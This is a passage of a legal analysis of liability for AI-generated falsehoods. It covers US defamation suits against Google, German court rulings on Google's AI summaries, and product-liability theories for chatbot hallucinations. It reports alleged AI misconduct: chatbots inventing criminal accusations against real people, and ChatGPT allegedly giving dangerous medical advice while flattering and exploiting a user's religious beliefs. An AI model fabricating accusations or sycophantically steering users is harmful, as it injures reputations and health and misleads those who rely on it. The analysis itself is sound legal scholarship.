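A model has no state of mind that a court would recognise, so the claimant has to show that people were at fault. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), by two lawyers at White & Case, suggests that courts may look for recklessness in how a company designed, trained or deployed its model, or in its failure to correct errors after a complaint. Adams explains that, for actual malice, the claimant must ultimately prove the guilty state of mind in the individuals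 responsible for the publication, not just in somebody at the company. Nobody at Google chose the words of a particular AI summary, though hundreds of people may have influenced them.

**Design choices.** A developer that deliberately built a model to defame someone would clearly act with actual malice. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, alleges something close to this in the Delaware case. His main evidence is the chatbot's output, which allegedly described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike and included a claim that the chatbot had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

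On 24 July 2026 Adams denied Google's motion to dismiss the case. At this stage Delaware courts must accept a claimant's factual allegations and ask only whether the claim could succeed. Adams thought it possible that the chatbot could examine its own programming and report on it accurately, but did not find that its account was true. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe the chatbot's statements about Google but not those about Starbuck.

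Google's objection is a good one because a language model does not automatically have access to its developer's plans or to records of other users' conversations. Without such access, its description of its own design is just more generated text, and the precision of a figure like 2,843,917 doesn't show that it is accurate. Google's internal documents would be far better evidence, and Starbuck can now ask for them. Careless design without any intent to defame would support a negligence claim, but would seldom prove actual malice on its own.

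Every developer knows that its models sometimes produce falsehoods. In *Walters*, Cason held that this knowledge was not enough to make OpenAI liable, because nobody at the company had any way of knowing that the particular answer Riehl received was probably false.

This reasoning depends on which error rate a developer knows. Suppose a developer asks its chatbot about a thousand firms, and the chatbot accuses 20 of them of crimes, 18 falsely. Only 1.8% of all the answers contain a false accusation, so the developer could honestly believe that a typical answer is accurate. But 90% of the accusations are false, so it would also have good reason to think that the next accusation was probably false, even without knowing which firm it would concern. No ruling discussed here decides whether that would amount to recklessness.

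If it did, a developer might prefer not to run the test. The Supreme Court limited this tactic in *Harte-Hanks Communications v. Connaughton* (1989), which held that deliberately avoiding the truth can be evidence of actual malice. A claimant would still have to prove that the developer stayed ignorant on purpose, and failing to investigate is ordinarily not enough.

Volokh argues that a model's repetition of a falsehood would probably meet the actual malice standard if the subject had reported the falsehood and the developer had not taken reasonable steps to stop the model from repeating it. The report gives the developer specific knowledge of the falsehood. This is the most promising theory for public figures, and both Starbuck and Keene rely on it.

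Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023 about Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. A Google employee corresponded with him about the problem but wrote in February 2024 that she had not been able to help and had resigned. Starbuck sent letters that reached Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The lawsuit lists 22 statements that Google's AI allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October, including false accusations of rape, a criminal conviction and participation in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

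The court had not seen the letters, so it did not know which statements they identified. Adams held that the letters might have covered all 22 statements and might have reached the people responsible for the model, who might then have done nothing. Starbuck will later have to prove each of these steps by clear and convincing evidence. Proving publication may also be difficult. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* reports Google's public response that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading. If only Starbuck received a given statement, Google did not publish it in the legal sense.

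Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that in May 2025 Google's AI summaries described Keene as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Keene says Google received two complaints that month and privately apologised for an unknown error. According to Bot Mutiny, Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in northern Illinois let part of the case continue in September 2026. Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure who must prove actual malice. Keene had to meet a higher standard than Starbuck because federal courts require a claim to be plausible, not merely possible. The ruling is likewise not a finding that Google did anything wrong.

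Keene's amended complaint of 14 October 2026 adds allegations that a summary repeated the claim about a life sentence in June 2026, more than a year after the first complaint, and that other summaries in July and September called Keene a gun dealer and a drug "kingpin". The alleged repetition is the stronger evidence of actual malice because Google already knew of that specific claim, whereas it could argue that nobody had warned it about the gun-dealing claim.

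### Blocking after notice, or judging the design

*Other Torts (Besides Libel) and Liability for AI Companies*, a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, summarises Volokh's proposal for a "notice-and-blocking" rule. After a person tells the company about a false statement, the company becomes liable if it learns that the statement is false but refuses to block it. The post argues that blocking should be relatively easy for invented quotations, because the company can add code to block a particular string of words.

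The rule is attractive because it fits the actual malice standard, is easy to apply and does not punish a developer for errors it could not have known about. It would also have given Keene a quick remedy if Google had been able to block every version of the claim about a life sentence.

But it protects only people who discover what a chatbot has written about them. Wolf River's executives learned of the alleged falsehood only when they pressed former customers to explain why they had left. A homeowner who reads about an invented conviction may call a different roofer, and the first one will never know. Even a victim who complains may get limited protection, because the rule by design rewards patching individual outputs, and a model can produce a different falsehood the next day. The claim about the Capitol attack appears four times on Starbuck's list, so blocking it could have prevented several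 of the alleged statements. It would not have stopped a claim that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg, which appears once.

It could also lead developers to remove true statements. A roofer who really had committed fraud could send a complaint too, and a developer facing thousands of complaints might find it cheaper to block every disputed statement than to check court records.

A claimant could instead argue that a defamatory answer resulted from negligent design. As in product liability, the claimant would show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk of false accusations. Volokh accepts that private claimants might succeed this way. Inforrm suggests one possible alternative design, in which the developer makes a chatbot recheck its answers automatically if it can find its own errors when a user asks it to look again.

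Experiments on abstention give this idea some support. Abstaining whenever two answers disagreed cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, so a similar check would more likely than not have prevented any particular error of the kind tested. A precaution that prevented only 30% of false accusations would still protect many people, but causation would be harder to prove. The experiment used short factual questions, and nobody has shown that the same check would work as well on accusations against local firms.

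The main weakness of the design approach is the cost of proof. The roofer would need an expert, access to the developer's system and evidence about what rival designs could do, over a $50,000 contract. The jury would then have to weigh the reduction in falsehoods against the loss of accuracy. In the GPT-5 experiment, the check also eliminated some right answers, which seems acceptable for a question about criminal records but might not be for other uses. Unlike notice-and-blocking, a successful design claim would give the developer a reason to protect people who had never complained.

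### Section 230 and the First Amendment

A developer might first argue that it is immune under Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information "provided by another information content provider". This statute is why people defamed on social media usually have to sue the user who wrote the post instead of the platform.

Volokh argues that the statute does not protect AI companies, because their models compose new text. The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so an AI company would be a provider of its own model's answers. In his view, this holds even if the model learned everything from other people's writing, because human authors also take words and ideas from elsewhere and are still responsible for how they combine them.

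This argument is strongest for an invented conviction, which no outside source supplied. It is weaker when a system quotes a false web page, and it is unclear how far it applies when a system paraphrases one. Wolf River's case could raise the issue for search suggestions as well as AI summaries. Inforrm quotes a report that Google's search box suggested a legal settlement when executives typed the company's name. If that suggestion merely repeated what other users had typed, Google would have a better claim to immunity for it than for a summary Google wrote itself. A Munich court faced a related question about whether AI summaries should follow the same rules as ordinary search results, according to ASIS International (2026).

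The cases so far do little to settle the matter. None of Cason's three grounds relied on Section 230, and neither did any of the three arguments in Google's motion against Starbuck. Google also accepted, for that motion only, that AI output can be defamatory.

The fault requirements in *Sullivan* and *Gertz* come from the First Amendment, even though it does not protect most defamation. If AI output had no constitutional protection, states could adopt a purely outcome-based rule, holding developers liable for defamatory falsehoods however careful they had been.

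Volokh thinks AI output is probably protected, mainly because users have a right to receive information and to use tools that help them speak. Developers may also have rights of their own, since they shape what their models write. But Volokh notes that in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, four justices suggested that decisions made by AI might receive less protection than those made by people. Bloomberg Government says the same case made the difference between humans and algorithms irrelevant, which is hard to reconcile with those justices' opinions. However, their doubts concern the company's right to speak and leave Volokh's argument about users largely intact. Unless courts reject that argument, American defamation law will continue to require fault.

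### Which conduct do the fault rules reward?

AEI's article on *Walters* argues that the ruling encourages AI companies both to warn users and to reduce errors. This is partly true, because Cason relied on both, but warnings are much cheaper, and Cason did not say how much error reduction would have been enough. The table compares the incentives that the fault rules create, assuming other courts follow the reasoning above.

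| Developer's conduct | Private claimant (negligence) | Public figure (actual malice) | Effect on misleading outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning users about errors | Helps the developer if courts follow *Walters* | Helps show good faith | Almost none |
| Blocking a reported falsehood | Helps show reasonable care | Removes the claimant's best evidence | Protects the person who complained |
| Matching rivals' efforts to reduce errors | Probably the strongest defence | Usually more than enough | Depends on the industry |
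| Doing more than rivals | Little extra legal benefit | Little extra legal benefit | Could lower the general rate |
| Measuring false accusations | Helps if the developer acts on the results | Could prove knowledge if it does not | None until the developer acts |

The developer's safest course for statements about public figures is to respond quickly to complaints. It has little legal reason to prevent the first false accusation, because a public figure can rarely prove that anyone knew about it in advance. Private claimants could demand more, but only if they can afford to show what a better design would have achieved.

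Few cases have tested how much the law could demand of AI developers. Starbuck settled an earlier suit against Meta in August 2025, and a court sent a claim against Microsoft to private arbitration, according to Haynes Boone. PPC Land reports that no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot as of late 2025. A negligence ruling that compared a developer's error rate with what a feasible alternative could achieve would change developers' incentives more than another ruling about notice, because a developer could not meet that standard by blocking a single name.

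## Why did courts in Munich and Berlin disagree about Google's AI summaries?

In Germany, the roofing firm could get a court order against the false accusation without showing that anyone had been careless. The order, which courts base on section 1004 of the Civil Code, requires only an unlawful interference with someone's rights and a risk that it will happen again. Damages under section 823 require intent or negligence, so without proof of either, the firm could stop the accusation but recover nothing for the cancelled $50,000 contract.

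A court can make such an order against an "interferer" (*Störer*). A direct interferer causes the harm by its own conduct, while an indirect interferer contributes to harm caused by someone else. German courts have long treated search engines as indirect interferers, as Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, so search engines are liable for the pages they link to only after someone has notified them of a manifest infringement. A court therefore looks at how Google handled the complaint if the words are someone else's, but at the statement itself if the words are Google's own. Two regional courts, ruling four days apart in 2026, disagreed about whose words an AI summary contains.

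### The Munich case

LG München I (2026), a judgment by a Munich regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) on 28 May 2026 in case 26 O 869/26, concerned a Munich publishing house with a subsidiary that mainly publishes books and magazines on technology and history. On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop together with "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The AI summary at the top of the page began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed the features of the supposed scam, including subscription traps and frequent name changes, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The same search on 26 January produced a different text with similar accusations and a new accusation about unexpected invoices after phone calls.

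The AI had apparently mixed up several companies. Both summaries linked the publishers to dubious businesses, and both cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers. The publishers submitted a sworn statement that no connection existed, and Google offered no specific evidence against it.

The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and referred the lawyers to an online form, which they then used. According to the publishers, a search on 10 February still produced a summary with similar main points. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment the summaries had changed, and some now included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. Google attributed the change to a revision through machine learning and argued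 that a court order was no longer necessary.

The court issued a preliminary injunction anyway, because Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if it repeated the statements and, by its own account, could not rule out that its algorithms would produce them again. The injunction bans eight allegations about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary. If Google breaches it, the court can fine the company up to €250,000 or detain its managers for up to six months.

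### Whose statement was it?

The court treated the summaries as Google's own statements for two main reasons. Google's AI had put the search results into its own words and structure, from the opening "Yes" to the advice at the end. More importantly, it had added claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court held Google responsible for the result because Google had introduced the AI and only Google could influence its algorithms.

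Google relied on two earlier rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 the court held that search engines need not check pages before linking to them, because people could hardly use the internet without search engines and the engines have no contact with the pages' authors. In 2013 it held that Google was in principle responsible for its autocomplete suggestions but normally had to act only once it knew of a possible violation.

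The Munich judges thought neither ruling fitted the case. They reasoned that links alone already make the internet usable, so an AI summary is convenient but not necessary. They also distinguished the summary from autocomplete, which suggests a question but doesn't answer it. In this case, Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam" and its AI summary had then confirmed it.

They also worried about leaving victims with nobody to sue. The owners of the linked pages had never made the false statements, so if Google had to act only on obvious violations, someone harmed by a less obvious falsehood would have no claim against anyone. This argument is persuasive for invented statements, but weaker for a summary that repeats a false statement from a web page, because the victim can sue whoever wrote the page.

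The EU's Digital Services Act did not help Google either. It protects companies that only host other people's content until they learn that the content is illegal, but the court held that Google was doing more than hosting. The act also leaves national courts free to order a company to end an infringement, so its protection matters less against such an order than against a claim for damages.

Google's lawyers argued at the hearing that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if readers could disprove it with further research. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, because many people read only the front page. The summary was complete in itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed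 if users had to check every link. A prominent warning inside the summary might strengthen Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly, but not its argument that they can check the links.

Under German law, Google also bore the burden of proving that any factual claims that seriously damaged a reputation were true. Google pointed to bad customer reviews, but the court held that anonymous reviews did not prove the claims in them. The court treated the central accusation, that the publishers were known for dubious practices, as an opinion. Opinions normally enjoy strong protection, but Google lost on this point too because the opinion rested on an invented connection. The judges also gave it less weight because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction.

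The court rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that they worked with a debt collection agency. The court did not consider this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it. The other concerned a claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts by dubious means. The court held that neither summary contained this claim. This is puzzling, because the last sentence of the first summary, as reproduced in the judgment, describes "a known scheme" in almost exactly those words.

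### Could Google have checked?

So far, this is close to a pure outcome rule, because the court did not need to know how Google had trained or tested its AI. But the judges considered what Google could have done, because the earlier search engine rulings rested on the idea that checking was impractical.

The Munich judges reasoned that Google could check its summaries, if necessary by automated means, at least by comparing them with the pages they drew on (LG München I, para. 39). This would have been quite simple here, since the first source listed did not mention the publishers. The judges left open whether a duty to check begins only when someone reports a possible violation, because the publishers had undisputedly complained and Google still had not made the comparison (para. 45). But they rejected the idea that Google had to check only for obvious violations.

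These passages fit awkwardly with the rest of the judgment, because if Google is a direct interferer, it must stop an unlawful statement whether or not it had a duty to check it. The judges may have wanted the order to stand even if a higher court found that the statement was not Google's own. That court could then uphold the order on the narrower ground that Google had received a complaint and failed to compare the summary with its sources.

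On the narrower ground, Google's liability would depend on its complaints process, as it does for links, and a false summary that nobody had reported would carry no legal risk. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), an article by the German law firm Grünecker, reads the judgment as imposing no general duty to monitor. It suggests that the passage on checking after a complaint may matter more to search companies than the question of authorship.

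### The Berlin case

LG Berlin II (2026), decided on 1 June 2026 in case 52 O 62/26 eV, concerned claims of trademark infringement and unfair competition, not harm to reputation. A company in a perfume and cosmetics group objected to Google's AI answers to users who asked for "scent twins", cheap perfumes that imitate famous ones. Both the AI summaries and AI Mode, a chat-like version of Google search, listed imitations of the company's brands and linked to the sellers. The company asked for an EU-wide ban, but the court held that it could rule only on conduct in Germany, and then rejected the claims.

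A company infringes an EU trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication and has some control over that use. The judges found that Google met neither condition. In their view, a reasonably attentive user sees the AI text as a new format for search results and does not expect Google to write content of its own. They also held that Google had no decisive influence over the text, which depended on what other people had published and how well it matched the user's question, and that Google only supplied the technical conditions for presenting that content.

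The unfair competition claim failed because the parties were not competitors. Google runs a search engine, earns nothing from the links in its AI texts and was not involved in selling the imitations. Any help it gave their makers was a side effect.

The company had also made clear that its case was not about whether Google had wrongly failed to act after a complaint, so the Berlin judges did not rule on the issue that the Munich court left open.

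### How much of the disagreement is real?

The courts reached different results mostly because they were deciding different claims. If they had exchanged cases, the Munich judges could easily have rejected the perfume company's trademark claim, because even if a summary is Google's own text, Google isn't necessarily using it to advertise perfume. The Berlin judges would have struggled to apply their reasoning to the publishers, because they assumed that the content came from other people's websites, and no website had linked the publishers to the dubious firms.

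SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reconciles the decisions by arguing that the perfume summaries in the Berlin case largely stayed within what the search results contained, while the Munich summaries went well beyond them. On this reading, a company takes on more risk the further its AI's summaries depart from their sources. That would give Google a reason to keep summaries close to the linked pages for everyone, not only for people who complain.

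The courts also disagreed about how people read AI summaries. The Berlin judges thought that users would recognise a summary of other people's content even if the AI did not refer to its sources. The Munich judges thought that users would accept a self-contained answer without checking it. Neither judgment cites research on the point. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that people who saw an AI summary followed links less often. This supports the Munich court's view that few people check, but it does not show whose words they think they are reading.

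The courts also disagreed about control, and each was partly right. Nobody at Google chooses the sentences in a particular summary, as the Berlin judges recognised. But Google decides how its AI summarises pages and whether anything checks the result, and even the Berlin judges noted that the AI follows the system's instructions for summarising. If the purpose of liability is to reduce false statements in general, the Munich court's idea of control is more useful, because a company can make structural fixes only by changing how its AI summarises pages or how the results are checked.

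Neither decision binds any other regional court. The Hamburg regional court had already taken a view similar to Munich's in LG Hamburg (2025), an order of 23 September 2025. The case concerned a reply that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted on the social network X. The reply listed Campact, a German campaigning association, among institutions that relied heavily on state money, and included the claim that a high share of its funds came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any, and xAI offered no evidence to the contrary.

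The Hamburg court held that it made no difference that an AI had written the post. Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users would give them particular weight, and xAI had adopted them by presenting them on the Grok account. According to heise online's *LG Hamburg*, xAI must ensure that its AI no longer makes the claim. The case was simpler than the Munich one because the post was public and xAI could delete it, whereas Google's AI writes a new summary for each search.

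Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes a later case in which Google rejected a complaint. On 28 August 2026, a doctor learned that Google's AI Mode attributed to him a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits, all of which concerned a different former professor. He wrote to Google the same day, but Google said it would take no action and did not change its position after a lawyer's letter in September. The regional court in Aachen then banned the false answers by preliminary injunction, holding Google responsible as an interferer.

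In September 2025, a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI summary could be unlawful under competition law but dismissed a surgeon's claim because the summary was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Vetrugno sees the rulings from Munich, Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm as converging. Those four do converge, but Vetrugno does not include the Berlin ruling.

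Higher courts have not yet settled the matter. Connor reported on 12 June that the Munich ruling was not final and that Google would appeal, but no appeal ruling had been reported by early December 2026. An appeal would go to Munich's higher regional court. The Federal Court of Justice does not hear appeals in preliminary injunction cases, so it could consider the publishers' dispute only after full proceedings. It may reach the issue sooner through the Hamm case, where the court allowed an appeal, according to Vetrugno.

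### Obeying the Munich order

The order bans particular allegations about two companies, as they appeared in two summaries, and does not require Google to build anything. German courts generally read such orders as covering new wordings of the same allegation, so a filter for exact sentences would not be enough. But Google could comply by switching off AI summaries for searches about these publishers. This would be an output patch, and the revised summaries that included a warning not to confuse the two businesses may have been one too. Nothing in the judgment indicates that summaries about other companies became more accurate.

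Process could still matter if Google broke the order, because German courts fine a company for breaching an injunction only if it was at fault. If a banned allegation reappeared, Google would have a reason to show what precautions it had taken. The court would consider only the precautions for two publishers, rather than for every business that people look up.

The prospect of further cases gives Google a stronger reason to improve its summaries. Once other courts follow Munich, any company that finds a false accusation against it in a summary can seek an order to stop it. Google may then have to pay most of the legal costs, as it did in Munich, where the court charged it 80% of the court fees. Checking every summary against its sources could prevent many of these disputes, but if only a few victims discover the false claims, it may be cheaper to deal with each one separately. Such an order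 also applies only to future conduct, so it does not make Google compensate a business for customers it lost before it complained.

A source check would not remove all of the risk. It would have caught the invented link to other firms, but it might have missed the claim that the publishers ignored written enquiries if a customer had made that complaint in a review. The Munich court required Google to prove such claims true, and a matching review was not proof. To be safe, Google would have to attribute the complaint clearly to reviewers or leave it out.

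In a public reply quoted by Techdirt, Google said that it invests in quality so that "the overwhelming majority of responses provide accurate information", and that the summaries reflect what is on the web. The first point may well be true, but it is a process-based answer to an outcome-based claim, and high average accuracy does not help a publisher that Google has wrongly linked to fraud. The second point does not fit the court's finding that none of the linked pages made that connection.

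A better objection is that Google might remove too much. Grünecker warns that treating every AI answer as the company's own statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. The burden of proof makes this more likely. If a roofer really had defrauded customers, but the evidence consisted of reviews and forum posts, Google might prefer to write nothing about the fraud. Techdirt suggests that Google could withdraw its AI summaries from Germany.

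The Munich judges were not convinced that liability would make AI search impossible, because Google had asserted this at the hearing without supporting it. The loss to search users would also be limited. If Google dropped its summary about a dishonest roofer, a homeowner could still find the reviews and news reports in the ordinary results. The court's argument that users can manage without the AI's answer applies less easily to chatbots, which usually don't provide a list of results.

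## When does a misleading answer count as a defective product?

The German courts had to decide whose statement an AI summary was. A product liability claimant can avoid that question by treating the chatbot as a product that may be unsafe.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the highest safe daily dose of paracetamol, a common painkiller. The usual limit for a healthy adult is 4 grams, but the chatbot answers 8. The user follows this advice for several days, suffers liver damage and loses €25,000 in medical bills and wages. Another user asks the same chatbot about a tax deduction, receives a false answer and pays €25,000 in penalties. Product liability law will probably help only the injured user, even though both errors may have occurred because the model output a guess when it should have output "I don't know".

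### Three kinds of defect

Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, a chapter for law students, explains that twentieth-century courts developed special rules for injuries from consumer products, and that these rules matter most where ordinary tort law would give the injured person nothing. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sorts defects into three kinds.

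A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from the maker's intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. For example, a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack is defective, however good the factory's inspections were.

A design defect is in the product's plan, so every unit made from that plan has it. The claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and that the product is not reasonably safe without that design. A warning defect exists if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

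At first sight, the false dose looks like a manufacturing defect, because most of the chatbot's answers are acceptable and the developer did not intend this one. Torys lists incorrect outputs among the failures that could lead to manufacturing claims in Canada, where the claimant would still have to prove negligence. If American courts also treated incorrect outputs as manufacturing defects, a claimant would need little more than a screenshot and a medical report, because a developer can be liable for a manufacturing defect even if it took care.

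Comparing a chatbot's false answer to a manufacturing defect fails because the developer serves the same model to everyone. The model that gave one user a false dose also gave other users correct ones, and it behaved as its training made it likely to behave. Kalai and colleagues traced false guesses like this to the way developers train and score models, which is part of the product's design. A claimant might reply that the developer's published standards, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, are the intended design, and that a false answer departs from them. But a car maker also intends its cars never to skid, and a skid does not prove that the factory built the car incorrectly. A manufacturing defect in a chatbot would be something like a server running a corrupted copy of the model.

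A warning claim is possible but less useful. Most chatbots already tell users that they make mistakes, so the injured user would have to argue that the warning was too vague, perhaps because the developer knew the chatbot was especially prone to errors about doses. Torys thinks claimants suing over AI medical devices may prefer warning claims, because faults in a complex algorithm are hard to identify. However, a developer that lost such a case could write a better warning and leave the false doses in place. Under the *Restatement*, a company should generally adopt a reasonable safer design instead of warning people about a danger it could have removed.

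A hallucination therefore fits best as a design defect. This is also the kind of claim most likely to reward a structural fix.

### Proposing a safer chatbot

For the false dose, the claimant could propose that the chatbot check every dose against the official information for that medicine and decline to answer if it found no match. Alternatively, the chatbot could decline whenever its repeated answers to the same question disagree, as in the GPT-5 experiment.

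An expert could test the chatbot on 1,000 questions about doses, with and without the source check. Suppose the check reduces wrong doses from 40 to 8 but also withholds 30 correct ones. It prevents 80% of the errors, so it would probably have prevented the one that injured the claimant. People denied a correct answer can read the leaflet in the packet, while a wrong answer can destroy someone's liver. On those figures, a jury would have good reason to find the alternative reasonable.

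Torys mentions other alternatives, including better-chosen training data and systems that stay within the task they were built for unless a person is overseeing them. Narrowing the task would suit a hospital's appointment assistant, but it would remove the main reason people use a general chatbot, so a court might well reject that alternative in that case.

The design test applies to the product, however diligent its developer was. Suppose one developer spends two years testing its chatbot with a team of doctors but never adds a source check, while a rival does hardly any testing but buys a source check that works well. The first developer could lose a design claim over a false dose, while the rival would have a good defence. The two years of testing would be important evidence in a negligence claim, but the claimant's expert in a design case can work with the finished chatbot and doesn't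 need evidence of how the developer managed safety.

The design test still overlaps with negligence, as Gabison and Xian describe. The risk must have been foreseeable and the alternative design feasible when the developer released the product, so the court has to consider what the industry knew, but it need not decide how hard this particular developer tried. The test is not a pure outcome rule either, because one answer that gives a false dose does not prove that the design was unreasonable.

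Some states make the claimant's task easier. In California, since the 1978 case *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a claimant can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The claimant can also show that the design caused the injury, and the company then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A claimant there may therefore not need to propose an alternative design. Nobody yet knows what a court would say an ordinary consumer expects from a chatbot's medical advice.

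### Are words a product?

An American court must first accept that the claim concerns a product. The leading case against claimants on this point is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which Judge Sneed rejected a claim by two people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. They alleged that the book was misleading about the most deadly species.

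Sneed, writing for a federal appeals court, held that a book's ideas and expression are not a product, though its paper and print may be. The court feared that liability without fault would deter people from sharing ideas, which it considered worse than discouraging inventions, as product liability sometimes does. It refused to exempt practical guides because it saw no clear line between a book on how to exercise properly and a book on how to live a good life. The court also rejected the negligence claim, holding that a publisher has no duty to check its authors' facts. Putnam had bought finished copies from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited the text.

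The claimants' better argument was that several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, including one that failed to show the highest ground near a landing site. Sneed accepted those decisions but distinguished them, reasoning that a chart is a technical tool, much like a compass, which can injure someone by leading them over a cliff, whereas a book about how to use a compass is pure expression. Sneed added that software that fails to produce its intended result might be another example of such a tool.

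A general chatbot can resemble either the chart or the book. When it works out a dose from a patient's weight and age, the user relies on it much as a pilot relies on a chart, but when it discusses how to live a good life, it is closer to the book. A developer could not use Putnam's main defense to negligence, because no outside author wrote the answer. But Sneed's remark about software was only an aside, made decades before any program could write an essay on request.

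In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations there. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas or expression in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

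This distinction is easier to apply to an age check than to a hallucination. A company can add an age check without changing what the chatbot says, but correcting a false dose changes the answer itself. The injured user should therefore complain that the chatbot gives doses without checking them, not merely that one answer was false. A developer would respond that this is still a complaint about expression. The claimant has the stronger argument when the answer is a number with an official source, since checking the source suppresses no idea or opinion. That argument is harder to make for advice that depends on judgement.

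### Suits over health advice

A California lawsuit may test these arguments. Quartz (2026) reports that Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in July 2026. According to the complaint, Winters spent months asking ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, about symptoms such as dizziness and unstable blood pressure. The chatbot allegedly advised him to rest at home in a recliner and said the problem would be serious enough for a doctor only after eight to ten more episodes.

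Winters later had a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung, and almost died. FindLaw reports an allegation that a treating doctor blamed the embolism on the immobility. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* says ChatGPT often mixed its medical advice with spiritual guidance, and Winters alleges that ChatGPT exploited a pastor's language and beliefs. If that is accurate, the case involves sycophancy as well as false statements.

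The suit alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT defectively and, according to FindLaw, that the company was too concerned with speed. The speed allegation is about OpenAI's conduct, so it would do more for a negligence claim. Evidence that a feasible version of ChatGPT would have sent the user to a doctor after the second or third episode would do more for the design claim. A simple source check would not be enough, because no official leaflet lists the right answer to a question like this. A chatbot that recommends a doctor too readily also causes wasted appointments and needless worry, which a jury would have to weigh.

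An OpenAI spokesperson, quoted in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*, replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care. As a legal defence, this relies on warnings, which do not excuse a company from adopting a reasonable safer design. The argument could still persuade a jury that Winters relied on the chatbot too heavily. The choice of court may help Winters, because California's state courts do not have to follow the *Winter* decision, in which a federal court applied California law.

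The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* describes what is reportedly the first suit to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice. AI CERTs' *OpenAI Lawsuit Tests Product Liability For AI Health Advice* describes another health suit, a 58-page complaint by parents, and says that lawyers expect early arguments over Section 230, negligence and design defects. These are allegations, and a company may prefer to settle before a court decides whether its chatbot is a product, as Character Technologies did.

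### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could decide by statute whether AI systems are products. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify them as products and create a federal right to sue when they cause harm. Injured people, the US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring claims. A developer could be liable for a defective design, a missing warning, a broken express promise about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous system. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it.

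Under the bill, claimants would not have to argue over *Winter*, but they would still have to prove a defect. The bill would help the roofing firm or the taxpayer only if its final text counted damage to reputation and purely financial loss as harm.

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that in autumn 2026 several senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, mainly because of cyberattacks by AI agents.

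*Law Proofing the Future* makes a general argument against statutes of this kind: courts can apply old, general rules to new technology, while early legislation tends to fix designs in place and protect established companies. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* supports the claim about courts, since the judge needed no new statute. But the settlement shows the weakness of relying on them, because general rules become clear only when someone litigates to the end.

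### Software and information in EU law

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the revised product liability directive, classifies software as a product. The recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, add that this includes AI systems and software used over the internet. A free chatbot also counts if a business supplies it. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its makers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it.

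The recitals also state that information, such as the content of media files and e-books, is not a product. This follows the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), a case similar to *Winter*. An Austrian newspaper had recommended leaving a poultice of grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader left one on for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not defective, because the advice was a service and the newspaper was only its medium.

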